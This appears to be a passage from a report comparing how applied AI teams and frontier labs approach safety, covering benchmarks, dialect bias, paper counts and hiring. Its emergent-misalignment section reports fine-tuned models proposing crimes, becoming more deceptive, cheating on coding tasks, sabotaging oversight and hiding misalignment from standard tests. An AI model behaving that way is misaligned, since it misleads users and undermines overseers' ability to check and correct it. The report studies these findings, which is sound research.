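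Both groups use safety benchmarks that correlate with general capability. Benchmarks for scalable oversight, which matters most to people who worry about superhuman systems, had some of the highest correlations. Most of the bias tests had low ones, so an applied team that improves its results on them has probably done more than buy a better model. Among the exceptions is a version of BBQ in which the question supplies the facts. It had a correlation of 76.8%, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety measure.

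A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. The shop benefits if next year's model invents fewer refund policies, whatever the reason. But a safety team has less reason to work on a problem that bigger models are likely to solve anyway. The weapons result points the other way, since the upgrade that helps the shop also gives a malicious user a more knowledgeable model. (WMDP tests what a model knows and not whether it would help.)

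People's enjoyment of agreement can influence human feedback, but that can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because the correlation was almost the same, at −65.6%, among base models, which haven't been trained to be chat assistants.

### The prejudice that remained

Human feedback can also fix the version of a problem that people look for and leave another version in place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers by their voices. They gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, the tweets began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy". The models then had to predict what the writer was like, using prompts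 that did not mention race.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans, or with writers of African American English, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
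| Judgments of people who write in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row was statistically significant, but the change in the second was not. The two models differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but whatever OpenAI did to improve the direct answers clearly did little to change the judgments of dialect. Larger models understood African American English better, but they were also more prejudiced against people who wrote in it.

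The prejudice affected the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they chose. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Nobody should run a trial like this, but companies do use language models to screen job applicants, and these models also matched people who wrote in the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

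Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that common collections of human feedback contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Some feedback may even teach a model to treat them differently. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found hidden dialect bias in judgments about housing, and the bias extended to Nigerian varieties of English. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained models to treat the dialects alike. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when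 it was given both versions together, as it would be if an employer used it to compare two applicants.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Bad training in one area can have unintended effects in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

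At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and got it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

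The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The pattern that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They think a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that training it on bad advice about cars makes it imitate the characters who would give such advice, including in their other behaviour.

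This is the best evidence that toxicity and misalignment can have a common cause, but a remedy for one may not fix the other. Even remedies aimed directly at misalignment have proved less reliable than they first looked. Wang and colleagues found that training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

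Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When it was also told to answer in a coding template, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then behaved well towards a user bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to one bored on a fishing trip.

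Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced emergent misalignment in one model, Qwen2.5-14B, with risky financial advice, and at first about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid cure disappeared. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier work claimed. That criticism is fair for the rapid cure, but they did reproduce the misalignment, as have several other groups.

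In the most thorough follow-up, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight openly available models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase. If a model deceived users in 60% of cases before training and 77% after, the rate rose by 0.17 out of a possible 0.40, so the change is 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43.

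| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination | Deception | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

A fifth model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because its unusual design limited what the training could alter. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset and used other AI models to judge the answers, so small differences mean little. But the contrast in the last row is large. A company that checked Gemma-4-31B for abuse and discrimination would have found almost nothing wrong, although the model had become considerably more deceptive.

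### What carries over

Success at one safety aim doesn't guarantee success at the others, but techniques for changing a model carry over fairly well if someone supplies the right examples. For instance, human feedback might teach a model to treat dialects equally if enough of the feedback dealt with dialect.

Careful choice of training data can serve both aims. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, found that training on online comments made models write less secure code, and that toxic comments made the problem worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong. The toxic pattern inside the model was already rising when only 5% of the data was bad and the usual tests still found nothing. A company that trains its rented assistant on old customer-service chats, including their mistakes, can therefore use research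 that began with worries about misalignment. It should still check whose speech it removes when cleaning the chats, because toxicity filters have often mistaken minority dialects for abuse.

Work on honesty may carry over in part. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, but that rate is still too high for a commercial product.

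Monitoring accounts works against harassment as well as against weapons, but, like filters, it works only while the company runs the model on its own computers.

Test results carry over least well. Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Rao and colleagues also tried a standard set of harmful requests on their misaligned model and saw little effect. Its new fault was giving harmful answers to innocent questions, which a red team would have missed if it had only asked for things like bomb instructions and slurs.

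Frontier labs could borrow one test from applied teams. Haq and Saldías collected more than 24,000 responses from two openly available models on subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said in standard English that they were Black, but almost never refused when the instructions were in African American English. Haq and Saldías didn't ask about weapons, so their results don't show whether dialect also weakens refusals on that subject. A lab could find out with little extra work by repeating its existing questions in several dialects.

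## What the two groups published

If applied teams and frontier labs meant different things by safety, their research papers should reflect the difference. Five studies have counted papers on AI safety, AI ethics or responsible AI, in samples ranging from 80 papers to several million. None was designed to compare the two groups, and each defines its subject differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

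### How many companies took part

In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent. They collected the 679,919 peer-reviewed papers these companies published on any subject between 2010 and 2022. To find the papers on responsible AI, by which they mean AI's ethical and social implications, they trained a classifier on papers from three conferences on AI ethics and fairness. They revised the study in January 2026 but did not add papers published after 2022.

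Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published at least one paper on responsible AI. This figure gives a company with a single AI paper as much weight as Google, so it can understate industry's interest. IBM, Google and Microsoft wrote about responsible AI at rates comparable to those of leading universities. Half of the 50 most cited papers from the three conferences had at least one author from industry.

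Company papers were also more often about explaining a model's decisions or algorithmic fairness, and less often about human rights or the environment. This emphasis fits the applied teams' agenda.

To see whether the research reached products, Ahmed and colleagues counted citations in patents. Between 2010 and 2022, American patents cited 88 of industry's responsible AI papers and 7,532 of its conventional AI papers, so responsible AI made up about 1.2% of the total. For university papers the figures were 396 and 15,236, or about 2.5%. These low shares may partly reflect how little of AI research was about responsible AI. Patents are also a poor guide to fairness work, because some fixes, such as recording more voices to improve a speech recogniser, produce nothing to patent.

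### What the frontier labs wrote about

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used a much smaller and more specific sample in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They looked for papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on "safe AI development", which they define as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80, published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

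| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | 1% |
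| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling a model that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The definition comes directly from the catastrophic-risk view, but the largest category is the one with the most obvious commercial value. Delaney and colleagues point out that human feedback makes a company's chatbots more useful and protects its reputation. They expected companies to concentrate on the parts of this work that would benefit them soonest, but thought three of the smallest categories (safety by design, deliberately misbehaving models and interacting systems) might progress slowly without money from governments, universities or charities.

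In a sample of 80, one company's research preferences can also shift the results. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the 24% reflects its preferences more than those of frontier labs in general.

The study by Delaney and colleagues can't show whether these labs neglected bias, because they counted work on bias only if it was relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents. They mention the large literature on testing models for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations only in a footnote.

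Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a definition broad enough to include both views. It covers any research that identifies or reduces harms from AI or makes models more reliable, before or after release, and one of its eight categories is ethics and bias. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability. They first searched by keyword, then used a language model to check the results and sort the papers based on their titles and abstracts. Five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) contributed to 383 of the selected papers, and six American universities to 795.

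Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues probably overstate their conclusion that work on ethics and bias now gets attention only from academics, because their study put each paper in only one category. A test for racial bias in a chatbot could reasonably count as either "ethics and bias" or "testing and evaluation". They had this problem with papers on sycophancy and persuasion, several of which ended up under alignment, so they searched for particular risks separately.

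The table gives some results of that search. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucination and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and addictiveness | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
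| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Papers on any of the risk areas searched for made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, which are central to the recent lawsuits. Companies wrote about errors at twice the universities' rate (1.6% of papers compared with 0.8%). Hallucination annoys customers in every market, so one would expect a commercial motive to show here.

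Some of the low numbers may come from the search terms. The medical search used "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only doctors and patients.

Ahmed and colleagues found that companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to responsible AI than universities did, while Strauss and colleagues found that companies devoted a larger share to safety and reliability, at 16% compared with 12%. These findings seem to conflict, probably mainly because the definitions differ, though the samples also differ in many ways. Ahmed's classifier was trained on papers from ethics conferences, while Strauss's total includes a great deal of alignment and testing research. Whether industry lags behind universities on safety therefore depends largely on whether training a chatbot to behave well counts as safety research.

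Strauss's sample is also poorly suited to finding applied teams' work on bias, because it includes only papers that mention terms such as "language model" or "transformer". It would miss most research on lending models, face analysis and speech recognition, where companies did much of their fairness work. Google DeepMind accounts for almost two-thirds of the company papers, but in this dataset the name also covers the rest of Google, so the totals don't separate the company's applied work from its frontier work.

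### Two communities at the same conferences

The two remaining studies sort conference papers by subject, regardless of who wrote them. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from machine learning, language and ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "copyright". They then used a language model to discard papers that contained these terms but weren't mainly about either subject.

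That left 6,442 papers. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both.

They then looked at who wrote with whom, among authors with at least two papers in the sample. They found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one community. If people in two groups of these sizes chose co-authors at random, only about half of the links would. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. Both percentages are lower than the overall figure because each link between the communities is counted in both of them but only once in the total.

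The separation is real, but it may be less complete than it looks. By the study's scoring, 51% of the authors in the network had written about both subjects. The three percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves those authors out or assigns each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the two communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random, so a few people seem to connect almost everyone in this kind of network, whatever their subject.

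Silva and Oduro drew on many of the same conferences and years but used a narrower definition of safety, taken from the frontier labs' frameworks and research agendas. They counted a paper as a safety paper if it was about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They classified papers about the reliability of more ordinary models separately. They used language models to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers, first to find candidates and then to confirm that safety or ethics was a main purpose.

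| | 2020 | 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 2,182 |
| Share of accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 4,226 |
| Share of accepted papers | 4.6% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, after more than doubling their share between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers grew in number as the conferences grew, and their share stayed roughly the same. This is some evidence against the distraction argument, at least for published research, because safety grew without displacing ethics papers. But the totals combine companies with universities, so one company could have cut its ethics research heavily without visibly changing them.

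Most of the growth in safety papers also came from topics other than catastrophes. Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the total. Only 28 of the 2,182 conference papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. Just one of those was about biological risk, although every frontier lab's safety framework covered biological weapons.

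### The same papers, counted twice

Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found nearly two ethics papers for every safety paper. To see how much of this difference came from definitions, Silva and Oduro compared the two studies' labels for 4,317 papers from conferences that both covered. The second row below is calculated from the percentages they report.

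| | Safety | Ethics | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,226 | 2,091 | 0 |
| Silva and Oduro, first pass | about 680 | about 1,940 | about 1,700 |

The two studies mostly agree on ethics but hardly at all on safety, even though they look at the same abstracts. Excluding papers on explainability, Silva and Oduro classify only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety, another 31% as reliability research, and 32% as general machine learning. Some papers in this last group use words like "safe" in a different technical sense.

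Neither choice is wrong. A self-driving car that fails to recognise an unusual stop sign is unsafe in the ordinary sense, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would have counted this as a safety problem. But frontier safety frameworks are not about such failures. Each study's balance of safety and ethics papers depends mostly on how it classifies cases like this one.

### One paper under five schemes

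*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic released in December 2022, fits both definitions of safety because it concerns both offensive replies and the supervision of more capable systems. Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short written list of principles, then used a model instead of people to judge which of two answers was less harmful. Anthropic wanted the resulting assistant to be harmless without being evasive.

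| Study | Is the paper in the count? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | No, because it is a preprint | Responsible AI |
| Delaney and colleagues | Yes | Improving human feedback |
| Strauss and colleagues | Yes | Alignment |
| Roytburg and Miller | No, because it is a preprint | Safety |
| Silva and Oduro | No, because it is a preprint | Safety (alignment training) |

Ahmed and colleagues name the paper as an example of substantial responsible AI research by a company, but their data include only peer-reviewed work. The last two labels follow from those studies' written rules. Roytburg and Miller, for instance, instructed their language model with an example of a safety paper: a new method of making language models less likely to produce harmful content.

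One of the best-known papers by a frontier lab is therefore missing from three of the five counts, and an applied team's paper can be missing from more. Amazon's 2018 paper on filtering the Alexa Prize chatbots could appear only in Ahmed's sample, because it is too early for the other four, two of which also exclude Amazon. Google's LaMDA paper would not appear in Delaney's sample, because Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind but not the rest of Google before April 2023.

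A paper's conclusion can also determine whether it is classed as safety or ethics, even when the subject is the same filter. Under Roytburg and Miller's rules, a paper that introduces a better way to stop a language model producing toxic text is a safety paper. Silva and Oduro class a 2021 paper on detoxification, evidently the one by Xu and colleagues, as ethics because it found that such methods damage text in African American English.

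### Looking for Amazon

The five studies reveal very little about Amazon. Strauss and colleagues left it out, as did Delaney and colleagues, and the two conference studies don't break their results down by company. Ahmed and colleagues compare companies with universities, but don't compare how different companies define safety. The five studies therefore cannot show whether applied teams and frontier labs published on different problems.

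The Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counts AI safety articles by company for 2019 to 2024, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two groups.

| Company | AI safety articles | Average citations |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Meta | 124 | 70.5 |
| Baidu (tenth place) | 76 | 63.1 |

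OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten. Taken at face value, the counts imply that Amazon published at least two and a half times as much AI safety research as either of them, which would surprise most people in the field.

The definition is again at least part of the explanation. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the count uses a "very broad definition" that includes AI safety, security and "related concerns", and a trained model picks out the articles, with some false positives. The total doesn't separate these topics, so Amazon's 194 articles could be about fairness in speech recognition, privacy, attacks on image classifiers or the control of superintelligence. The total is good evidence that Amazon researchers published regularly on problems that somebody would call safety, but it doesn't show which meaning of the word they had in mind.

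Amazon's total averages about 32 articles a year, and Delaney's 80 papers from three frontier labs average about 31 a year for all three combined. These rates can't be compared, because most of Amazon's articles might fail Delaney's test and many of the labs' papers never reach an academic index. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the large open database they used, and had to collect them from the company's website.

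Article counts also don't measure readership. In Strauss's data, which cover all generative AI research and not only safety, OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, compared with 32 for Microsoft's. A few frontier-lab papers can influence what other researchers mean by safety more than hundreds of articles from a larger company.

Informal counts have the same gap. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a LessWrong forum post, sorts the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. It leaves out other companies because their publications are harder to collect and because they are "less important". That may be true for someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, but as a result the people most interested in counting safety papers have tended not to count those from applied teams.

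A proper comparison wouldn't be very difficult. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, and a researcher could add each author's employer and compare Amazon, IBM and Microsoft with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under one set of definitions. The researcher would then have to run the same classifier on the companies' own websites, because a comparison limited to conferences would miss much of what the frontier labs write.

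### What companies don't publish

Even a perfect count of papers would miss work that companies don't publish, and they withhold some kinds of work more than others. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, whereas research on resisting attacks can help attackers. Robustness may therefore make up more than 13% of the labs' actual work, and interpretability less than 24%. Safety research can also make a model more capable, which gives a company a commercial reason to hide it from competitors. Some work also goes unpublished because nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper.

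Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about harms in products they already sell. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company's detailed records of how people use its AI may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which could help someone suing the company. Few papers cover released products, but the count can't show whether companies weren't studying those products or were studying them and their lawyers discouraged publishing the results.

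Frontier labs also publish some of their most relevant results in documents that these studies ignore. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards such as GPT-4's, so they miss work that belongs to each view of safety. The labs' reliance on such documents helps explain why Silva and Oduro found only one paper on biological risk. Labs were running tests for biological risk, but they reported them in documents written for model releases rather than in conference papers.

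Applied teams never write up much of their work. Nobody writes a paper about changing an image captioner's labels, for example. Only four papers in Strauss's database deal with moderation and filtering, although companies had been selling filters since 2023. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of AI Fairness 360, a free IBM toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness and methods of reducing bias. A count of patent citations would miss every product team that used it.

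These gaps can reverse a comparison. Suppose an applied team completes 60 fairness projects in a year and publishes 6, while a frontier lab completes 20 and publishes 12. Judged by publications, the lab appears twice as active on fairness, although it completed a third as many projects.

Changes in the number of papers over time are also an unreliable measure of safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public papers fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that Google DeepMind may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons, and that it was also shifting from pure research to developing the Gemini products. A drop in its safety papers after 2023 could therefore mean less safety work, more secrecy, or more engineers fixing problems in Gemini without writing about them.

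## Whom the companies hired and which teams they cut

Companies pay safety staff whether or not they publish anything, so hiring may show priorities that a count of papers misses. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, used hiring to study why companies publish AI principles. They began with 8,734 companies that held an American AI patent or had placed at least five AI job advertisements in 2019. Their assistants searched the web for each company's principles and found 125 sets, so about 1.4% of the companies had any.

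Ahmed and Jia counted US advertisements for AI jobs that required a PhD. A one-unit rise in that measure was associated with 22% higher odds that a company had principles. About 4.7% of the companies with AI patents had principles, and a 22% increase in the odds would raise that to about 5.6%.

It also isn't clear how big "one unit" is. Ahmed and Jia say they took the logarithm of the number of advertisements and averaged it over three years, so one unit would mean multiplying the number by about 2.7. But the highest value in their data is 17.1, which on that scale would be about 27 million advertisements a year from one company. They may have added the three years' logarithms instead of averaging them, in which case one unit is a rise of about 40% in each year. The 22% comes from 496 observations, not 8,734, because the calculation needed each company's revenue, staff numbers and research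 spending.

Their explanation is that companies adopt principles to attract AI scientists, who are scarce and many of whom care about responsible AI. Some of the findings fit this explanation, since the link appeared for jobs in deep learning, the technique behind modern language models and the field with the worst shortage, but not for other AI jobs that required a PhD. Companies with more AI patents were no more likely to have principles, which counts against the idea that building AI is enough to make a company cautious.

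None of this shows what any executive was thinking. A company that hires more deep learning researchers is probably doing more research, and its own staff may notice more dangers. Ahmed and Jia acknowledge this possibility but argue against it, because research output explained little more once they accounted for deep learning jobs. However, a company that hires more of these researchers may also get more attention from journalists, which they didn't measure. They also have no data on whether principles affected where scientists chose to work.

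One episode supports their argument better than the regression does. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that applied machine learning to drone footage. That October Google withdrew from consideration for another Pentagon contract, worth $10 billion, citing a conflict with its new AI principles.

Interviews suggest a different motive, the fear of bad press. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, and all of them mentioned it. Good press mattered much less. One person worked for a social media company that feared criticism so much that it avoided any visible work on responsible AI. Companies can have both motives, and a scandal can damage recruitment as well as reputation. But company principles mostly concern matters such as privacy and fairness,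 so either motive explains the applied teams' agenda better than the frontier labs'.

### The jobs on offer

Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 practitioners. Most of the advertisements fell into seven occupations.

| Occupation | Advertisements | Main duties | What employers wanted |
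|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Research on fairness, explainability, safety, alignment, privacy and auditing | Usually a PhD in computer science or a related field |
| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assessing the effects of AI systems and putting policy into practice | Often a PhD, plus some data analysis |
| Data scientist | 10 | Testing models for fairness and transparency | A quantitative degree and programming |
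| Engineer | 8 | Building tools to test for bias, safety and alignment | Experience of software and machine learning |
| Manager | 7 | Bringing responsible AI into products, or starting a company programme | Business sense and technical experience |
| Director | 4 | Setting strategy for the whole company | Experience of leading teams |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpreting laws and dealing with regulators | Knowledge of the law and of AI |

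Rismani and Moon grouped fairness and alignment work under the same occupations, so their figures can't show how many jobs reflected each view of safety. They searched for phrases such as "AI ethics lead", which would miss many jobs at frontier labs. They also took job advertisements from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on existential risk.

Employers didn't always hire the kind of people they asked for. They mostly asked for managers with a technical degree, but most of the managers Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media or policy and had taught themselves about AI ethics.

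The job advertisements allow a closer comparison, but few from this period survive because companies usually take them down once they fill the job. Of ten surviving advertisements from 2022 to 2024, three each are from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, one is from Amazon, and none are from Microsoft or Meta. These ten are not a representative sample of the companies' advertisements.

Amazon's job posting *Applied Scientist, AWS Responsible AI*, online in June 2024, describes a researcher who works alongside the teams that build AWS's services. Amazon wanted "measurable success" in seven areas, listing safety first and fairness second. Applicants needed a PhD, or a master's degree and at least four years' experience, and had to have built machine learning models or developed algorithms for business use. Amazon preferred but didn't require a "passion for Responsible AI".

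In May 2022 DeepMind advertised jobs on two teams in its technical AGI safety group. One of them, the Alignment team, studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. Its members had a lot of freedom, but they had to explain how any project they proposed would reduce existential risk. An AWS scientist would more likely have to explain how a project would help a service team.

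The other team, Scalable Alignment, was closer to the applied teams. It wanted AI systems to do what people want even when people can't easily tell what that is, and its targets included subtle biases, factual errors and deception. DeepMind invited applications from people who cared about the harms in Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 list, if they were keen to remove even the cases that humans have trouble detecting. It also wanted cognitive scientists, who needed no machine learning experience, to design experiments on human judgment. DeepMind was still recruiting for the team in 2024, when its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* described language models as possible causes of "both near-term and long-term harms". By the end of that year it was also hiring for a team devoted to humanity, ethics and alignment (Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Humanity,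 Ethics and Alignment*).

Anthropic's three advertisements, all from mid-2024, are for jobs carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. The *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)* would build "gold standard" tests for catastrophic risks, which would help decide each model's safety level. The *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* would also turn test results into recommendations and do threat modelling, which means working out how a model might cause harm before anyone has seen it do so. The third advertisement is for a risk manager, who would look for ways the company might fail to keep its promises, partly by running "fire drills".

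The risk manager would help the Responsible Scaling Officer brief Anthropic's executives, and so would work close to the people who decide on a release. The AWS scientist would deal with "internal and external stakeholders", which could mean almost anyone. But job advertisements don't show a company's full reporting lines, and Anthropic's engineers may have been as far from the decision as Amazon's.

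OpenAI's Superalignment team had the most ambitious brief. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Superalignment* says the team aims to ensure that a system "vastly smarter than humans" follows human intent. The team's methods include using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. OpenAI offered researchers and engineers between $245,000 and $450,000, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI is hiring for new Superalignment team* (2023). Amazon's range for the AWS job was $136,000 to $222,200. These figures somewhat overstate the pay gap, because Amazon's are for base pay before shares and bonuses, and cover cheaper parts of the United States.

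Much of the same expertise would have qualified someone for safety work on an applied industry team or at a frontier lab. A machine learning researcher with a good publication record could have applied to both AWS and OpenAI, so the two kinds of teams competed for staff even when they were in different companies.

### Responsible AI staff inside product companies

At the start of the period, many people did responsible AI work without having a job title for it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Some companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

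These volunteers often had to persuade colleagues that the problem was anyone's responsibility. One collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential people in the company. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Some had trouble explaining the extra work in their performance reviews, and by October 2020 several interviewees had left their organisations.

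Being hired to work on responsible AI didn't bring much authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly and willing to help until a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got "in the way of somebody's product launch". Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff often had to ask them for both.

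The staff adapted in ways that make their work hard to see from outside. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This was probably a good tactic, but it could make a fairness project look like ordinary quality control. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes a related habit called piggybacking, where staff attach fairness checks to something the company already requires, such as a privacy assessment. Some staff worried that this would compromise the work in the long run.

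Ali and colleagues also found that the lack of a pass mark was a practical problem. When ethics staff showed engineers how to compare a model's results for different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. At a company that made its money from user engagement, an intern's team had to prove that an intervention would cost less than leaving the harm alone, which the intern never saw anyone do.

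Frequent reorganisations made things harder for people without formal power, who depend on knowing whom to ask. One intern had three bosses in three months. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would have to blow the whistle without protection.

These accounts come from a small group of people, some of them frustrated. Ali and colleagues invited more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. But the same complaints recur in much larger bodies of evidence. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. In many of them,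 staff described severely understaffed teams, and the few jobs in design, user research and policy were often insecure.

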